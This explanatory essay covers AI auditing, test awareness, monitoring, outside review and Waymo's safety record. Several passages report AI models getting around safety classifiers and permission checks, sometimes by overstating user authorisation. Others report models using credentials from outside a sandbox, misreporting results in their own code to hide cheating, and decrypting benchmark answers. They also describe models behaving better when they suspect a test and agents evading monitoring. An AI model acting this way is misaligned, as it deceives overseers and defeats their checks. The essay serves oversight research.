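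Researchers can avoid the problem of artificial flaws by testing a method on known natural ones. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let training change only 5% of the adapter's weights, false claims reached 64% of the level they reached when training could change all the weights. The corresponding figure was zero for both rage and recommending hard drugs. They got a similar result with Google's Gemma 3, which expresses apparent distress in long conversations.

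Two natural flaws are too few to give a detection rate. Tests on natural flaws also favour those that are fairly easy to find, since somebody has to find them first. *Would this change your answer?*, a paper that uses the auditing-game method, acknowledges that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Models trained to deliberately underperform are a particular concern, because existing methods have not detected them reliably.

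### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have a serious flaw, that an audit finds 70% of such flaws, and that it never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw and the audit misses 30 of them. The other 900 pass as they should. So 930 models pass, and 30 of those, or 3.2%, are flawed. In general, if *p* is the share of models with a flaw and *d* is the share of flaws that the audit finds,

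chance of a flaw after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The audit has cut the risk from 10% to about 3%, a worthwhile reduction. But the 70% detection rate would come from planted flaws, and the rate for natural ones could be quite different. The share of models with a flaw is also a guess, so the table includes results for a second, more pessimistic guess.

| Share of natural flaws the audit finds | Risk after a clean result, if 10% of models are flawed | If 50% are flawed |
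|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 41.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 23.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

Someone who has no idea of the detection rate can say only that the risk is no higher than it was before the audit.

Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because each clean result makes it more likely that any remaining flaw is one that this kind of audit tends to miss. If each audit independently had a 70% chance of finding any flaw, three clean results would cut the risk of a flaw from 10% to 0.3%. But if there were an even chance that any flaw was of a kind these audits find only 10% of the time, one clean result would leave a risk of 6.3%, and three would leave 4%.

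A different kind of audit is more useful at that point, because it may not miss the same flaws. Kane and colleagues make this argument for their own method, which relies on how fast a model learns rather than on its answers to questions.

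## Claude in 2026: the developer's review before release and the outside check on it

Anthropic runs several kinds of audit on a model before release and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, known faults and safeguards. A recent example is the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, which relaxes those safeguards.

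### What Anthropic examined

Much of the card concerns the model's behaviour in simulated tasks. In an automated audit, AI models set up situations for Claude and score what it does. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section commentary, lists other tests, which cover the model's honesty, its bias in its own favour and its response to impossible tasks. Anthropic also reviewed what the model did during pilot use.

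One test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's November report on the release. That is far below the 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model, but almost the same as the 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, from September.

Other tests measured how much the model could help someone do harm. In a biology exercise, participants had 16 hours to work on a difficult project with the model's help. Graders estimated that the results would have taken 15 working days to produce without help. For results produced with Opus 5.5, they estimated 8.4 days. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's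 higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. The 15-day figure is only an estimate, and timing a team working without the model would be better evidence.

Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Days earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had cited the lack of a sustained doubling as evidence that the risk was still limited. Because the estimate is so close to two, the decision depends heavily on the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

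Reviewers can also read the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. This reasoning often helps explain an action, but it may leave out things that influenced the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the September predecessor, reports that the model was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the company for exposing written reasoning to grading during training. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write it whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

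### Turning activations into text

Anthropic therefore examines activations as well. One of its tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built from copies of the model under study:

1. Researchers run the model on some text and record its activations at one point, which form a long list of numbers, *x*.
2. One copy of the model receives *x* and writes a description of it.
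3. Another copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original list. Its attempt is *x̂*.
4. A training program adjusts both copies to make the error, |*x* − *x̂*|², as small as possible.

Suppose *x* is just (3, 1). If a vague description leads the second copy to guess (1, 2), the error is 2² + 1² = 5. If a more informative description leads it to guess (2.8, 1.1), the error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Training therefore favours descriptions that carry more information about the activations.

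Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the tool's descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, even though it had not written that it was. The researchers checked such findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. These checks were necessary because descriptions often contain false claims, as Bazzani and Mossing found, so a description is most useful as a lead to investigate.

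A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, is designed to find internal representations that a model can put into words. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The paper introducing the lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), compares these representations to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use to reason. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives planning where to go shopping as an example of this activity, and contrasts it with adjusting one's posture. If the comparison holds, the lens could reveal some of a model's deliberate reasoning but would miss its more automatic processing.

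None of these tools gives a complete account of the model, and Lindsey reports that producing one is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team.

### Test awareness

Test awareness weakens behavioural tests, because a model that behaves better whenever it suspects one will look safer than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

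Anthropic used a narrower measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined each conversation from the automated audit and a judge scored how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the tools had linked this to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations scored that high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The institute's figure is higher partly because a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it.

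A simple formula shows why this matters. Let *q* be the share of test conversations in which the model suspects a test, *s* how often it misbehaves in those conversations, and *u* how often it misbehaves in the others. Then

measured misbehaviour = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

In real use, the model presumably has less reason to suspect a test, so its behavior is better predicted by *u*, the rate when it does not suspect one, than by the measured rate. Suppose the measured rate is 2% and *s*, the rate when the model does suspect a test, is 1%. If the model suspects a test in 43% of cases (*q*), *u* is about 2.8%, so the test is only slightly misleading. If *q* is 96%, *u* is 26%. These are not estimates for Claude, because the values of *s* and the measured rate are invented. But they show that a low measured rate is weak evidence of a low rate in real use when the model nearly always suspects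 a test and that suspicion changes its behavior.

The card has little on that second condition. Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, but cheema complains that the company hardly estimates the size or even the direction of the effect. Keeping the situation the same and changing the model's awareness would measure it better, as Anthropic did when it weakened an internal pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing conversations in which the model suspects a test with the rest would not settle the question, because a strange situation may prompt both suspicion and misbehaviour.

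In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside researcher peralice (2026) tried something similar with Fable 5.2, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 responds to signs of a test much more than its predecessor did.

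The same work shows how a model can mislead the person checking it. In most of peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 was reported to have cheated in only a few cases, and a closer look showed that it had misreported numbers in its own code. These cases had first looked like grading errors because they were so rare, and especially because of what the model had written about its solutions.

However, test awareness does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use at OpenAI. In each long task, an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's actual objective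 improved its results, and telling it a wrong one made them worse. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour.

A model that recognises a test can also score higher than its ability warrants. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure facts on the web, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Correct answers obtained this way are not evidence that the model is good at searching.

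Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. That use is reasonable, but most users would take the phrase to mean more.

### Monitoring the model in use

Tests before release can't cover everything users will ask, so developers also monitor their models afterwards. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat this monitoring as one of three parts of oversight, along with audits before release and investigations after something goes wrong.

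Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes several ways the company monitors its own staff's use of Claude. Automated systems review the model's work afterwards, and classifiers (programs that sort text or actions into categories) can block some actions before they happen. Changes to code also go through review. In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. It also caught the model starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases, which exclude any the monitors missed, made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

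Lindsey writes that Anthropic also runs production monitors built on research tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces many false alarms when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million contain serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Someone then has to find the real cases among all these alarms, which is easier if a second, independent check can first remove most of the false ones.

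### METR's review of the risk report

A system card describes one model. In its risk reports, Anthropic makes a broader argument about whether its models could cause a catastrophe, including through misalignment (acting on goals the developer did not intend). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put this risk at very low but not fully negligible in October 2025. By August 2026 the company had raised its estimate to low because of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

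The August report breaks the argument into eight claims. An important one is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects most of what they do and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons:

- Its experience with earlier models suggests that this is unlikely.
- When its researchers deliberately designed training to cause problems, the results gave some reassurance.
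- The training of the current models seems somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment of the current models makes it unlikely.

Four independent reasons are much stronger than one, but the first and last may not be independent. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models rests partly on assessments of those models, which could also have missed a type of misalignment that its methods cannot detect. The company lists some related weaknesses, including that test awareness may be more common than it believes and that models may have stronger hidden abilities. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment exists.

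METR reviewed this argument in October. It asked whether the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed, and whether the report gave good reasons to think so. Its reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of the withheld examples, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

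A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for long. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release, it found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR was uncertain, but still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. METR's October conclusion gives little reason to expect safety methods to improve as quickly as capabilities, even though better models also make better tools for auditors.

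The review also shows why outsiders need to see what a company leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR told readers that, with stated exceptions, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. This is useful because readers can't judge the importance of a redaction themselves. In October, only a reviewer who had seen the withheld material could tell readers that it mattered.

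### Reviewers inside the companies

Outside reviewers have usually had limited access and little time. METR tested Mythos 5.2 mostly through the kind of interface that software developers use. It also drew on a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher and other information from Anthropic. METR received no payment. It drafted the published summary, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

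In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR's test of Mythos 5.2 | METR staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, plus information from Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Inside the company, within an agreed scope |
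| Publication | METR approves the final text | METR reports, and Anthropic has no veto | Each group publishes independently |
| The company's control over the text | Can review and edit the draft | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

On paper, METR's arrangement at Anthropic gives reviewers the most freedom, because they don't have to know in advance what to look at. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement brings in four groups with different expertise, so one may notice what another misses, but each has to stay within its scope. A lot depends on how the companies use their powers. Even a narrow redaction can remove the most important example, and a report published after a model's release is less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

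Closer access has already revealed problems. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training that produced GPT-4o's flattery. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that gap by questioning the finished model. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

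METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them, and METR has no legal power over it. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, and they report to an authority that can order the bank to change.

Some reviewers also have commercial ties. Goodfire has reportedly discussed a sale or partnership with OpenAI. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but it gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is assessing. METR, by contrast, gets much of its influence from its reputation for independence. But a company could end METR's access too, and few groups have the expertise to replace it.

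### Audit standards and compulsory inspection

Companies use "audit" for everything from a week of queries to months of work on site. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, heads AVERI, a non-profit that develops audit standards but does not carry out audits.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of one system, similar to the outside tests that companies already arrange. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and relies less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors would verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. Such verification would be strong enough to support an international treaty, but the highest levels require technology that still needs development.

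METR's test of Mythos 5.2 is close to level 1. Its embedded staff can look much further, though access alone would not protect them if a company hid something. A published level would help customers who see only that a product "passed an audit", but it would not show whether the product was safe, since even a very thorough audit can end in a bad result or in uncertainty.

These standards have little force if a company can decline the audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei therefore calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and on-site evaluators at the leading AI companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and it might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

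Reviewers' salaries would be a small part of the cost. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, six reviewers would cost $3 million a year, which is very little for a leading AI company. A delay of up to three months would cost much more, particularly if competitors abroad don't have to wait. Both costs would be harder for a smaller company to bear, which is a good reason to limit the duty to developers of the most capable models.

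Secrecy is a harder problem, because people with wide access could leak a model's weights or a company's plans, and each additional account gives hackers another target. Reviewers can do much of their work on the company's machines, as NASA did in Toyota's offices. That protects the material but lets the company control the conditions of the review. Barr's team, which had its own secure room and more time, found things NASA missed.

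Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that it already mostly follows. But the same suspicion applies more strongly to voluntary review, because companies choose their reviewers and negotiate the terms.

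There is good evidence from another industry that these terms affect what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as within the limit when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

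A law on AI could copy all three changes by having a regulator assign the reviewers, pay them from a levy on the companies and send a second team to repeat some of the work. Repeating the work would be the hardest part because few people can redo an audit of Claude, whereas another team can remeasure a chimney's smoke in an afternoon. Compulsory inspection also would not give reviewers better methods. METR already had access to non-public material and still could not rule out misalignment.

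### Proving that the audited model is the one served

Customers also need to know that an audit applies to the product they are using. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and in a later report METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". The UK institute also tested a pre-release version. Developers have good reason to let outsiders test early, while there is still time to fix what they find, but later training could change the results.

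Companies that run other developers' models sometimes serve something different from the original. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. A statistical test found a difference in 11 of the services. The cause can be innocent, such as compressing the weights to save money, but an audit of the original would not fully cover the altered version. The test needs only queries, so an auditor could keep sample answers from an audited model and compare them with the public product's answers. The test could miss a change that affects only rare requests.

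Cryptography can provide a stronger guarantee. During the audit, the company computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even one weight changed. The auditor publishes the fingerprint. When the company later sends an answer, it attaches a mathematical proof that weights with this fingerprint produced the answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer can check it without learning anything else about the weights.

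It may seem that a customer would have to repeat the whole calculation to check it, but there are shortcuts. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that two tables, *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, multiply to give *C*. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes *n*³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

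*C* × *r* = *A* × (*B* × *r*)

This takes about 3*n*² steps, which for 10,000 rows is 300 million instead of a trillion. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*. Proof systems for neural networks use more elaborate checks based on the same idea.

The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Running such a model normally takes seconds, and the leading chatbots are probably much larger. Methods have improved since, but proving every answer of a popular chatbot is still impractical.

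A company could prove a random sample instead. If it secretly used a different model for a share *d* of its answers, the chance that *n* random checks would include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d* is 1%, 300 checks would give a 95% chance of catching the substitution and, at 15 minutes each, would take 75 hours of computing. The company would have to record a fingerprint of every answer before it learned which ones the auditor would choose. Otherwise, it could behave honestly only for the checks.

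Special hardware is more practical today. Some chips can sign a statement about which software and weights they have loaded, and a customer's computer can check the signature. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip usually slowed language models by less than 7%. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers with physical access to the machine have also defeated such protections, and the company running the machine always has that access.

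Both methods can show only which model is running. A fingerprint of the weights could not distinguish Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2, because they differ only in their safeguards. To cover the whole product, the company would have to fingerprint the system prompt, the filters and any other software that affects the answer as well, and publish a new fingerprint whenever one of them changed. Even that would not catch a product that behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory, but it lowered their emissions when it detected a test.

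## Waymo: trusting a product for its safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Passengers can't inspect the driving software, and few would understand it, but they can look up how often the cars crash. This crash record also avoids the problem of test awareness because it comes from ordinary use.

### The case for relying on the record

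People already judge human drivers by how they drive and their past record. An examiner watches a learner drive for a while and an insurer looks at past claims, but neither knows what goes on in the driver's brain. A Waymo passenger mostly wants to arrive unhurt, and injuries are fairly easy to count. If the cars became much more dangerous, the count would rise, so a passenger who relies on the count is justified in trusting the cars.

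Understanding how the software works might add little to the evidence from its safety record. An engineer who knew exactly how it chooses a path would still need road data to know how often the cars hit someone. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 840 more injury crashes. Anyone who wants to keep the cars off the road until people can understand the software has to accept those extra crashes or show that the figure is wrong.

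Much of the software is learned. According to Waymo's description from December 2025, neural networks combine the data from the car's sensors, predict what other road users will do and propose a path, which a separate layer of software checks. In unusual situations the software can request information from a remote worker, so the safety record reflects the whole service, including these workers.

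### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo publishes a comparison with the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published rates and reductions imply roughly these numbers:

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
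| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. A count of 183 would typically vary by about √183, or 14, by chance, which puts the reduction in injury crashes between about 79% and 85%.

A more serious worry is that the comparison is unfair. The human figures cover everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also increase the human injury count, because a federal study estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human figure would be about 696 and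 the reduction 74%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without the adjustment. The analysts could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

Waymo's researchers designed this method and published it in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less common, close to Waymo's own result. The researchers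 had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

The two analyses differ most on San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 35% there and 71% in Los Angeles, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The analyses cover different crashes and different years, but the benchmark probably matters too. IIHS's benchmark covers the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. If that weighting overcorrects, the true reduction in San Francisco is below 90%.

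The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions another limitation, that driverless cars often travel empty and so have fewer people inside to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good answer, though it doesn't show that empty cars have no effect on the injury figures.

*Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, a Streetsblog USA article (2026), argues that being safer than the average driver is not enough. Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. Nobody can make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. There is also no good public data on taxi drivers, although many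 passengers are choosing between a Waymo and a taxi.

Other driverless-car companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and according to IIHS only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. So a passenger in a competitor's car can't make the same argument for trusting it.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles reveal little about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). That chance is 5% when *rn* = ln 20, which is about 3, so

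*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is 3/*n* per mile. If the true rate were any higher, the fleet would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse.

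Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly that distance, but people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two.

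Waymo's car did not cause the first impact in either crash. Leaving out such deaths would still favor Waymo, because the human rate includes drivers who were not at fault. But the national rate counts a death in a multi-vehicle crash only once, so attributing the whole death to Waymo would count against Waymo too heavily. The national rate also includes freeways and motorcycles. A fair comparison needs a benchmark that covers the same streets and counts deaths the same way.

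Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare death rates. The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths makes a lower death rate likely, though a system could avoid most serious crashes and still do badly in a rare kind of fatal crash. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below 1.09 per 100 million miles, 578 million miles would give it about an 87% chance of proving that the rate was below 1.09.

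Small improvements are far harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

### When the software or the roads change

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor agrees that this assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation anyway, because if a company's evidence is too weak even assuming that nothing has changed, its safety claim is certainly too optimistic.

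How soon a bad update shows up in the safety record depends on what it made worse. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. Assuming five million, they would have about 3 injury crashes a week at their current rate and about 19 at the human rate. An update that made them as dangerous as the average driver would be obvious within a week or so. One that doubled the injury rate would take longer to detect, because 7 crashes in a week could be bad luck. An update that made only fatal crashes more likely might go unnoticed for a year or more, since the fleet would need 55 weeks to drive 275 million miles.

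The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so the results are weak evidence about winter driving elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars had a serious fault.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company reported more than a dozen such incidents to the regulator NHTSA in June and later resumed the rides.

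*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving Waymo cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but three days later three of its cars entered lanes that were marked with cones as closed (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Another car had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, and at the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix.

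Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. A crash record would therefore have missed them even if it had included freeways. If one in ten had injured a worker, the 11 incidents that autumn would have added about one crash to a total of 183, which would hardly change the average. That average is still good evidence for a passenger on a city street, but it is almost useless to a road worker, who relies on the cars to stay out of closed lanes.

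Waymo may not have foreseen the fault in May, but by November it knew about the fault and had wrongly expected its repairs to work. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

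An explanation of how the software made its decision would be more useful to engineers here than it is to a passenger. Engineers can't tell from a crash record why a car entered a closed lane. Before sending the cars back onto the freeway, an engineer who knew the cause could better predict whether a repair would also work with a different arrangement of cones.

### Safety cases

Before it reopens freeways to Waymo, the DMV wants proof that the company's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo could present that proof as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

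A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones that people can check. For example, a company that claims its cars stay out of closed lanes would have to show that they detect cones at night and in rain, recognise a closure when some cones are missing, and stop safely when the sensors give conflicting information. The evidence for each claim could come from simulations, a private track and monitored driving. A regulator can ask for more evidence for any of them, and an incident on the road can reveal which claim was false. Waymo says it prepares a safety case before releasing a system, setting standards for each type of hazard and checking the evidence against them.

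The law requires safety cases in some other industries. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil installations in the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles. NHTSA can investigate faults and order recalls, but it does not approve driving systems before companies put them on the road. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles, is voluntary. California requires permits, and in 2025 its DMV proposed that companies submit a safety case with their permit applications. Such a rule could be effective because the DMV can restrict a permit, as it did in November.

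The company seeking approval usually writes the safety case, so it has a reason to look for evidence that its system is safe rather than evidence of danger. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A regulator therefore needs enough expertise to challenge the company's argument and enough access to repeat some of its tests.

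### Medicines and readable rules

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine often relies on treatments that work without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. Theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so London thinks careful evidence of accuracy should usually count for more than an explanation of how a system works.

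A medical failure supports this view. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The explanation was plausible and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a randomised trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

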